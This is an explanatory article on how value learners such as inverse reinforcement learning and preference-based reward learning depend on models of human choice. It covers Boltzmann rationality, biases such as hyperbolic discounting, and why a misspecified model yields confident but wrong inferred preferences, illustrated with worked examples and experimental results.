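# Detecting when a value learner's model of human rationality is wrong

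## How a value learner models human choice

A value learner infers what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback, then acts on that inference. Examples include a navigation app that uses data on which roads drivers take and a social network that picks stories based on a user's past clicks. Developers of language models do something similar when they train the models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. These systems learn a reward function, a numerical description of how good each outcome or action is for the person.

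A value learner cannot observe a person's reward function directly. It observes choices, and to infer preferences from them it must assume something about how preferences lead to choices. This assumption is the learner's human model. The usual models are simple, but people misjudge, forget, give in to temptation and act on old information. A learner with a wrong human model can become confident of preferences the person does not have. The learner or the people responsible for it therefore need ways to notice the error, find its source and act more carefully in the meantime.

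### Learning rewards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers a reward function that explains it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for it. Economists had studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at almost the same formulas. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

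A reward function lets the system work out what to do in new situations. Copying the behaviour would be simpler, but a copy is only reliable in situations like the recorded ones.

A value learner can learn from comparisons as well as demonstrations. In a comparison, the system shows a person two options and asks which is better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both kinds of evidence, and several others, as choices from a menu, the set of options open to the person at the time. The menu is explicit in a comparison and has two entries, while in a demonstration it is implicit and contains everything the person could have done. Pressing a robot's off switch is also a choice from a menu, whose options are to turn the robot off or let it carry on.

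### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee every morning. The same choices could come from a person who prefers tea and tends to pick what they like, or from a person who prefers coffee but reliably picks the drink they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which converts any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. Every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward function and output that behaviour anyway. The pairs that fit perfectly include a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed habit, one who perfectly maximises short-term reward and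 values doing exactly what they did, and one who perfectly minimises short-term reward and hates doing exactly what they did.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Those three absurd pairs take hardly more description than the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of someone's wants and biases takes much more. Flipping the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the description, so every sensible account has a counterpart of similar length with the opposite values. This part of the argument is semi-formal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language. They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning claims about the planner or the reward that observation cannot supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, given how often they agree about who is being irrational.

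The ambiguity between wants and biases differs from the older ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that, for a standard model of noisy choice, an observer can largely remove the older ambiguity by watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments. Watching in more environments does not, in general, remove the ambiguity between wants and biases. A check on a human model can therefore expose one that predicts choices badly, but good predictions do not show that the inferred reward is correct. In an example from Rawat and Rust, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it fits the choices perfectly, but the result is generally not what the person values.

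### Three standard human models

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use one of three models of human choice, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares.

The first model is optimality, which assumes that the person always chooses an option with the highest value. Each choice then gives the learner a hard constraint that no other option on the menu was better. The model doesn't allow for mistakes, so if someone picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday from the same menu, the learner must conclude that they value A and B equally.

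The Boltzmann-rational model softens this. The probability of choosing option c from a menu is

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ on the menu. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach the optimal ones. Jeon and colleagues offer one justification: among all patterns of choice that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount, this is the one that assumes the least else about the person. For sequences of actions, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced r(c) with the total reward the person can expect by taking an action now and acting optimally from then on.

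That last clause describes someone who errs today but plans as if they will never err again, which is a little odd. The third model, maximum causal entropy, avoids this. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, where entropy measures how evenly the person spreads probability over actions. "Causal" means that the bonus counts only the randomness in the person's own actions, given what they know at each step, and not randomness in the world.

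The two noisy models coincide when a choice ends after one step, but they can differ when it takes several. Suppose a person can go left to a single café worth 1, or right to a street with two cafés worth 1 each. Take β = 1 and weight the entropy bonus by 1. The best outcome on each side is worth 1, so a Boltzmann-rational person goes left half the time, and the three cafés get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the visits. Under maximum causal entropy, the right side is worth ln(e + e), about 1.69, and each café gets a third of the visits. If the person follows this second model but the learner assumes the first, the learner will see equal visits and wrongly conclude that the person likes the left café less than the other two.

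Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person always takes the best option, but that each option's value includes a private, shifting component the observer cannot see. So the formula leaves open whether an unusual choice was a mistake or what the person really wanted at that moment.

### From one comparison to a belief

With two options, A and B, write u(A) and u(B) for their rewards. The Boltzmann formula gives

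P(B) = exp(β·u(B)) / [exp(β·u(A)) + exp(β·u(B))].

Divide top and bottom by exp(β·u(B)), write d for the value gap u(B) − u(A), and this becomes

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·d)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing B equal β·d. Once β is fixed, we can calculate the value gap d from the observed choice frequencies.

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible reward function. After observing a choice, it multiplies each probability by the probability of that choice under that reward function, then rescales the results to sum to 1. These updated probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, d = 1 (the person prefers B) and d = −1 (the person prefers A), treats them as equally likely, and sets β = 1. In the learner's model, the person picks B with probability 0.73 if d = 1 and 0.27 if d = −1. If the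 person picks B, the posterior probability that they prefer B is 0.73. A second pick of B raises it to 0.88.

The human model determines how much each choice changes the learner's estimate. With β = 3, the first choice alone would have raised the estimate to 0.95, and with β = 0.1, only to 0.52.

### Ways for the human model to be wrong

Misspecification means that the true process behind the choices is not among those the learner considers possible. Statisticians often use a narrower definition, given in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), under which a model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. Skalse and Abate use a broader one, counting a human model as misspecified whenever it maps rewards to behaviour differently from how the person does, even if some wrong reward reproduces the behaviour exactly.

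A value learner that assumes the wrong noise level can still fit a person's choices. A person with β = 2 and a value gap of 0.5 between two options chooses exactly like a person with β = 1 and a gap of 1. The mistake rescales the inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for sequential tasks. The learner still ranks the options correctly but gets the size of the gap wrong, which is a problem when it weighs the gap against a penalty measured on another scale.

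Systematic bias is worse than random noise because the errors are all in the same direction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that treats deviations from rational choice as random noise will predict this person's smoking very well and conclude that they value smoking.

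The learner may also be wrong about what the person believes. In a post on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner's model assumes that the person has full knowledge, the learner will take the walk as evidence that the person likes walking.

A value learner may also be wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys margarine because the butter has sold out, the choice is not evidence about how much they like butter, but a learner that assumes butter was available will treat it as evidence that they prefer margarine. This error is especially likely with demonstrations, because nobody sees what else the demonstrator could have done.

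Missing features are a fault in the reward part of the model. The learner builds the reward from features, which are measurable properties of an outcome, such as price or delay. For example, drivers' routes reflect traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. If the learner has no measure of scenery, it may infer that a driver who keeps taking the coast road enjoys long distances.

Finally, the data may come from several people whom the learner treats as one. Two people with opposite tastes who share an account look like a single indifferent customer. Large datasets often hold short snapshots of many people, and Steinhardt and Evans compare the difficulty to that of reading an opinion poll, where a two-point rise in a candidate's support could mean that 2 percent of voters switched to the candidate, or that 6 percent switched to the candidate and 4 percent switched away.

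These faults can be hard to tell apart. Someone who takes a long detour around a doughnut shop might be avoiding temptation, or might be heading to a restaurant they wrongly think is open. People also change as they learn, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even the earlier work on modelling human errors assumed that behaviour stays fixed over time.

Adding detail to the human model helps, but Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, doubt that anyone can build a model entirely free of misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

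### An impatient person

Suppose a person who is impatient only when a reward is available today chooses between a small reward, A, and a larger one, B, that comes a week after A. On 50 occasions A is available today, and the person picks B 15 times. On another 50 occasions both rewards are delayed by a further month, and the person picks B 40 times.

The learner uses the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The learner assumes that a delay common to both options does not affect the choice, so it fits a single value gap, d = u(B) − u(A), to all 100 choices. The fitted gap is the log odds of choosing B, ln(55/45).

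| Choices | B chosen | Fitted gap d |
|---|---|---|
| A today, B in a week | 15 of 50 | −0.85 |
| Both a month later | 40 of 50 | 1.39 |
| All pooled | 55 of 100 | 0.20 |

The person in the data mostly takes A on some kinds of occasion and mostly takes B on the others. Pooling these choices wrongly suggests a faint preference for B throughout.

Ordinary impatience cannot explain the switch. Economists usually model impatience as exponential discounting, in which each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor γ, a little below 1. Delaying both options by 30 days multiplies both values, and so the gap between them, by γ³⁰, which shrinks the gap but keeps its sign. An exponential discounter with a gap of −0.85 today would have a gap between −0.85 and 0 for the later pair and would pick B at most half the time, but this person picks it 80 percent of the time.

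Hyperbolic discounting, which Evans and colleagues build into their human model, does allow preferences to reverse. Suppose a reward's value is divided by (1 + delay in days). Then $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person prefers the $100. If both rewards are pushed back thirty days, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers the $110. The 100 choices do not show whether this impatience is an error to correct or a want to respect.

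### Why the posterior gives no warning

A Bayesian learner's posterior measures its uncertainty, but a bad human model does not generally make that posterior wide. The probabilities must sum to one over the hypotheses the learner started with, so when every hypothesis is bad, the least bad one still gets most of the probability. The posterior therefore shows how the hypotheses compare with each other, but not whether any of them is good.

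Under its assumption, the learner's posterior depends only on how often the impatient person chose B, which was 55 times in 100. The posterior would be the same if the person had chosen B 55 percent of the time on both kinds of occasion. With a flat prior, it puts 95 percent of its probability on gaps between roughly −0.2 and 0.6. After 10,000 choices in the same proportions, that range narrows to between 0.16 and 0.24, far from the two gaps that describe the person's actual behaviour, −0.85 and 1.39.

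When its model of human choice is wrong, the learner converges on whichever wrong parameter value predicts the data least badly. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi describe the general result in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), where they explain that under a false model the posterior concentrates on the best attainable approximations to the data. They add that the resulting error in the quantity of interest can range from none to profound, so someone has to check the model using something other than the posterior. Collecting more data generally doesn't fix a misspecified model, although it does reduce the influence of a poor prior.

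In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she puts it off until the last day. A learner that models her as optimal apart from random noise is very confident after six days that she does not care about the task. When she does it, the estimate returns to about where it started, because the learner now attributes the whole episode to noise. A second learner, which also considers hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that she does not care, given the same observations.

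## Where human choices depart from the Boltzmann model

A learner that can pick any reward function can explain almost any pattern of choices, so researchers testing the Boltzmann-rational model have to establish the reward without inferring it from the choices being tested. Some give people points or teach them a scoring rule. Others measure how much one group likes the options, then predict what a second group will choose from a different menu. Most of these experiments are small, and in several the researchers compare the Boltzmann model with an alternative they designed themselves.

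### Duplicate options

Under the Boltzmann formula, the probabilities of choosing options a and b have the ratio

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β·[r(a) − r(b)]).

The sum over the menu cancels in the ratio of two options' choice probabilities, so no other option can affect that ratio. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made it an axiom of choice in 1959, and a year later the economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample, which *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) summarises. Adding a near-copy of one option should mostly draw choices away from that option, but the axiom requires it to draw them from every option in proportion to how often each was chosen before.

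In the usual example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route at the same times. A commuter who doesn't care about colour should still drive half the time, but the Boltzmann model now gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus a probability of one third each.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked 77 people to choose routes around an obstacle on a grid. The first group had one route on each side, equally long, and 47.5 percent went left. The second group, of 37 people, had the same left route but three similar routes on the right. If the extra routes were as good as the original, the Boltzmann model predicts that only 23 percent would go left, but 41 percent did. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 26 to 56 percent, so the result is evidence against the Boltzmann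 prediction but doesn't settle whether the extra routes drew some people away from the left. From the second group's choices, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer that the left route's reward is about 0.7 higher than each right route's, although the first group chose the two sides about equally often.

Bobu and colleagues instead propose dividing each route's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar routes exist. The three routes on the right then have the combined weight of one, and the predicted share going left stays at 47.5 percent. Psychology had produced a different solution much earlier, Amos Tversky's "elimination by aspects" (1972). In this model, a person picks a feature, drops every option that lacks it and repeats, so similar options compete mainly with each other. But the analyst has to specify the features. The 2026 paper finds the same fault in machine-learning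 models that choose between options with the Boltzmann formula, and proposes estimating the overlap between options from the model's own internal representations of them.

When a system learns from demonstrations, the Boltzmann model is likely to give too much probability to groups of near-identical options. A robot arm's possible paths form a continuum, with many near-identical paths through open space and few through a narrow gap. A comparison between two fixed options is less prone to this error because there is no third option that could duplicate one of them.

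### Choices under risk

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, but as long as β is positive, the best option is always the most likely choice. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) reports situations in which most people chose the option with the lower expected reward.

In one study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. Most people stopped when the light had a 95 percent chance of turning red, which was the better choice, but most also stopped when the chance was 5 percent and accelerating was better. They did so whether or not they knew the odds, and with or without an eight-second limit.

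In a second task, people built a tower of cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stayed up, but it collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower, and the ten participants in a laboratory study chose it in 75 percent of trials. The Boltzmann model predicts that people choose the stable tower at most 50 percent of the time, and it reaches 50 percent only at β = 0, where choices are random.

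Kwon and colleagues compared the Boltzmann model with cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and may feel losses more strongly than gains. They scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between predicted and actual choice shares, so lower scores are better. In the driving study, prospect theory scored −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3. For the online tower choices, the scores were −8.7 and −1.3. Prospect theory's close fit to the tower choices is only weak evidence for it, because it has six adjustable parameters and was scored on the same choice shares it was fitted to. The evidence against the Boltzmann model is stronger, because no positive β lets it predict that most people will choose the option with the lower reward.

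That failure depends on treating points as the reward. Suppose instead that a score is worth its square root, so each extra point is worth less than the last. The certain 20 points are then worth about 4.5 and the gamble about 2, so a Boltzmann-rational person would usually build the stable tower. A value learner with a flexible reward function could fit these choices by inferring that people want to avoid risk, even if their caution is a bias.

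A much larger experiment tested the Boltzmann model with this flexibility built in. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. The researchers used neural networks to learn the best version of each theory, then tested that version on gambles that were not used in training. The accuracy below is the share of pairs for which the theory correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

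| Theory | What it can learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with Boltzmann choice | How much each payoff is worth | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also how people weight probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | When to switch between two sets of payoff values and two sets of probability weights | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any pattern across the two gambles | 84.81% |

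Weighting probabilities added less than one percentage point. The largest gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble, which contradicts the two-option version of Luce's axiom. If each gamble has a fixed value, the log odds of choosing between gambles must add up. For example, if the log odds of choosing A over B and of choosing B over C are both 1, the log odds of choosing A over C must be 2. People's choices did not follow this rule closely.

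The gap between simple and complex theories was widest for pairs that set a likely loss against high uncertainty, and for pairs in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. In the Boltzmann model, people become less likely to choose the worse gamble in the second kind of pair as the difference in value grows. The mixture of theories instead gives that choice a fixed probability, which suits people who occasionally misread a problem or click at random, however obvious the answer.

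*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) later extended this approach to situations where the outcome depends on another person. It analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. A neural network again predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories.

### Errors that persist

The Boltzmann model treats errors as independent, so once the reward and the current situation are known, a person's past choices don't help predict the next one. Suppose the model gives a 20 percent chance that someone will take a slightly longer route to work. They should then take it four days in a row only about once in 600 cases, and the predicted chance for the fifth day would still be 20 percent. But anyone who had watched this person would expect them to take the longer route again.

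Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, moved the randomness from single actions to whole policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. In their model, a person has policy π with probability proportional to exp(β·J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Better policies are still more likely, but a person keeps the same policy, so an observer can use each action to help predict later ones.

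A test of the idea used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The models predicted each action from the play so far. The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens tested. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other players, although its only human data was the earlier part of the same three-minute game.

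Some of that gap arises because most recorded actions were "stay", so a model could score well just by predicting it. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions, the Boltzmann model's predictions improved but remained worse than the policy model's. The researchers had also set β to 10 for both models without fitting it to the players, so the experiment does not show how well the best-fitting Boltzmann model would have done.

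A simpler extension, from Lerner's (2024) *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function of the situation, so that a person can choose more carefully in some situations than in others. The learner would still mispredict the impatient person, who usually picks the larger, later reward only when the smaller one is not available today. If the learner assumes the same value gap between the rewards in both situations, changing a positive β can move the predicted share of choices for the larger reward closer to 50 percent or further away, but not across it. The policy model could predict this person's choices because it can learn a different habit for each situation.

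### Comparisons that track regret

Developers often ask people to compare two short clips of behaviour, such as a van driving across a map. To apply the Bradley–Terry model, they have to assign each clip a value, usually the sum of the rewards earned during it. This sum ignores where the clip starts and ends, so a car speeding towards a wall can score better than one that has just escaped a crash with only a scrape.

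Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given position. Suppose a van is four steps from its destination and each step costs 1. One clip shows it moving two steps closer, and another shows it moving two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the second a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. If people follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 but use regret in place of reward, 98 percent will prefer the first clip.

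To find out which description fits better, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. They measured each model's average log loss, where lower is better, on preferences not used for fitting. A coin flip scores 0.69, while summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the observed answers. Regret therefore improved on the coin flip by about 70 percent more than summed reward did, but neither model came close to predicting individual answers.

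A second test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. This is evidence against summed reward as the measure of value, but not against the Boltzmann formula, which the regret model also uses. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar task.

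*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) followed up by examining what a learner infers when it assumes such preferences are based on summed reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried instead to make people fit the model. Showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret moved their answers towards what that number predicted. Training people to calculate one of these numbers also worked in the game they trained on. In a new game, training in summed reward still had an effect but training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. Answers given without training were already closer to regret than to summed reward.

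The wording of the question also had a small effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers towards summed reward, though each group had only nine people. A question about "better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect in the same game. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes significantly shifted answers towards regret instead. The right human model can therefore depend on the interface as well as the person, so a designer who rewords a question may need to check the model again.

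### The case for the Boltzmann model

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls the Boltzmann model the most popular model of random human error in reward inference. Its appeal is that it turns any reward function into choice probabilities with a single extra number, β. For one-step choices with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, so a standard optimiser won't get stuck on a poor fit. Richer models need more data and more assumptions. Kwon and colleagues warn that their prospect-theory model could overfit when data are scarce, and the model also requires the probabilities the person faced.

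The Boltzmann model often predicts well too. In the gambling data, the version with learned payoff values was only 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained network, which Peterson and colleagues use to estimate how well any theory could do. With about a quarter of the data, it outperformed every earlier hand-written version of expected utility. In the driving study, the Boltzmann model was as accurate as prospect theory when the light was likely to turn red. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it 93 percent of the time. The risk-related errors appeared when expected rewards were close, so a designer can check those choices first.

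A better model of human choice also matters less when data are plentiful. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences they had collected into training sets of different sizes and used each set to learn a reward function for the delivery van. With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. Some of the preferences had been collected specifically to help the summed-reward model, which led to worse driving than random moves when those preferences were left out.

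The Boltzmann model sometimes works better than the more elaborate similarity-based model. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who followed one model or the other, and each learner recovered the reward better when its assumption was true. They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. A learner cannot list every path the arm could take, so it works from a sample, and its conclusions can change with the sample. In a task where people kept the mug away from a laptop, the similarity-based learner's conclusions from one person's demonstration varied less when the samples were small, but the Boltzmann learner's varied less when all 12 demonstrations were pooled. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could not show which learner was more accurate.

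Good average predictions can also hide large errors in particular situations. The pooled model of the impatient person predicts exactly how often they choose the larger reward overall, but it overestimates that share by 25 percentage points when the smaller reward is available today and underestimates it by 25 points when both rewards are delayed.

The harm from such errors depends on how much they distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the inferred reward, under certain conditions on how choices vary with reward. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that a learner that treats a systematically biased person as merely noisy can do worse than one that ignores the person's behaviour altogether.

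## Which errors in the human model corrupt the inferred preferences

Every human model is wrong somewhere, so the people responsible for a value learner have to decide which errors to work on. Some errors change only the scale of the inferred reward, while others can make the learner recommend the opposite of what the person wants, no matter how many choices it observes.

### The best-fitting wrong value

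A misspecified learner usually settles on the best-fitting wrong value, which is the parameter that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the model's predictions. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012) that for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior becomes an ever narrower bell curve around this value. Their earlier *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) showed that the posterior also gathers near the best-fitting points in models with infinitely many parameters.

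Take 10,000 choices by the impatient person, half with A available today (B chosen 30 percent of the time) and half with both rewards delayed (80 percent). With a single gap d, the learner must predict the same probability q of choosing B every time. The best q minimises

½·KL(0.3, q) + ½·KL(0.8, q),

where KL(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The mismatch is smallest, at 0.13, when q is the average, 0.55, which corresponds to a gap of d = 0.20. A gap of −0.85 would predict the choices with A available today perfectly, but its mismatch over all the data would be 0.27. A gap of 1.39 would fit the delayed choices, with an overall mismatch of 0.29. The estimate of 0.20 has a standard error of 1/√(10,000 × 0.55 × 0.45), or 0.02, even though neither menu has that gap.

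The best-fitting wrong value also depends on which occasions are in the data. If A were available today on 80 percent of occasions, the person would pick B 40 percent of the time overall, and the fitted gap would be −0.41. The gap becomes negative once such occasions exceed 60 percent of the data, so two learners with the same human model could observe the same person on different occasions and infer opposite preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a related point about comparisons pooled from many people. The fitted score partly reflects how the developers sampled those comparisons, so it is not a neutral measure of human preference.

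The posterior's width can be wrong too. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a learner that assumes its measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the learner's 95 percent interval contains the true mean only about 49 percent of the time. Tempering the posterior, which means raising the likelihood to a power, can correct the width but does not move the likelihood's peak.

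*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that when several values fit equally well, the posterior need not settle. Suppose a learner with β = 1 considers only d = 1 and d = −1, but the person picks B at random half the time. Each choice of B adds 1 to the log odds that the person prefers B, and each choice of A subtracts 1, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 choices they are on average about 80 away from zero. The learner is then almost certain of one preference, but with enough further choices it will become almost certain of the other.

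### Errors that leave the best policies unchanged

A wrongly inferred value does harm only if it leads to worse decisions. In 2023 Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each of the three standard human models can tolerate. They assumed that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, so the fit does not reveal the error. They then asked whether the inferred and true rewards have the same optimal policies, and whether both rank all policies in the same order.

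| Assumed human model | The learner finds the optimal policies if | The learner ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person's most likely actions are always the best ones | The only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition is known | The only error is in the weight on randomising |

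These results concern the human model rather than a particular algorithm, so they apply to any algorithm built on that model (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

Under the optimality model, the learner treats every action it sees as a best action, so a single slip creates a false tie. The Boltzmann model tolerates slips better but can still misrank options. Suppose three drinks are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a person, who picks them 40, 25 and 35 percent of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 correctly ranks the first drink best, but it places the third above the second by ln(35/25), or 0.34, so it will recommend the worst drink when the first runs out. An error in β cannot reverse the order of two options because it multiplies all the gaps by the same positive number.

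People do not always meet even the weaker condition. If people in the cup-tower experiment wanted points, the Boltzmann learner would identify the wrong tower as best. It would also misjudge which reward the impatient person prefers if that person wants the larger one but usually takes the smaller one when it is available today.

Errors in β also do more harm in practice than in the theorem, which assumes unlimited data. With few observed choices, a learner that sets β too high treats slips as deliberate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in simulations and a user study that overestimating rationality can badly damage the inferred reward. Fitting β to human data helped, even when people had systematic biases. The paper recommends fitting β separately for each type of feedback. Suppose someone cares equally about comfort and price, but the evidence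 about comfort comes from careful demonstrations with β = 3 and the evidence about price comes from hasty comparisons with β = 1. A learner that uses β = 1 for both will conclude that comfort matters three times as much as price.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

None of the three standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner assumes the wrong discount rate or the wrong dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to outcomes). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that, however small the error in either, the results are not guaranteed to be even nearly correct. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate and dynamics would give nearly correct results.

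Very different reward functions can predict the same behaviour. Suppose a traveller can reach a city directly or through a village, and a learner assumes that each step of delay multiplies value by 0.95. The learner cannot tell any reward function apart from a version with 95 more reward for going to the village and 100 less for the next leg. Both predict the same behaviour because the later loss is worth 95 at the start, which cancels the gain. If the traveller's real factor is 0.90, the later loss is worth only 90, so the village route gains 5 and may become the better one. If the real factor is 0.949, the route gains only 0.1, but making both changes 50 times larger brings the gain back to 5.

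This argument depends on reward functions in which large rewards almost cancel. A designer may be able to rule out such functions in advance, but Skalse and Abate warn that the true reward function must be among those that remain.

Wrong dynamics cause a similar problem. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, a person steers a vehicle across an icy grid. When they steer right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so a learner can't tell from the person's steering on ice which function they have. On dry ground, where steering right always moves the vehicle straight right, the first function rewards steering right and the second penalises it.

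Some narrower settings allow a bound on the error in the inferred reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies reward learning from comparisons of behaviour when the learner cannot observe everything and its model of the world is inexact. The bound includes a term for the inexact model as well as the usual term for limited data.

No exponential discount factor γ fits the impatient person, and even a learner that assumes the right kind of discounting may not be able to infer their preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally does not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

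### Measuring how wrong a reward is

Doubling every reward doesn't change the decisions, so the difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of error. In their paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, which removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect how policies rank, scales what is left to a standard size, and compares the results. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5. A small distance limits how much true reward a learner can lose by optimising the inferred reward. When the discount rate or dynamics are wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

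Skalse and Abate also proved that if a human model's predicted behaviour varies continuously with reward, a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a large change in the inferred reward. With β = 1, a person picks B 50.25 percent of the time if the gap is 0.01 and 49.75 percent of the time if it is −0.01. A shift of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, which gives the maximum STARC distance of 1.

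In this example the mistake barely harms the person, because they hardly care which option they get. Skalse and Abate agree that such tiny rewards are not very worrying. But the theorem still holds if every reward function must have a certain overall size, because even a large function can have only a tiny part that affects how policies rank.

### When small errors stay small

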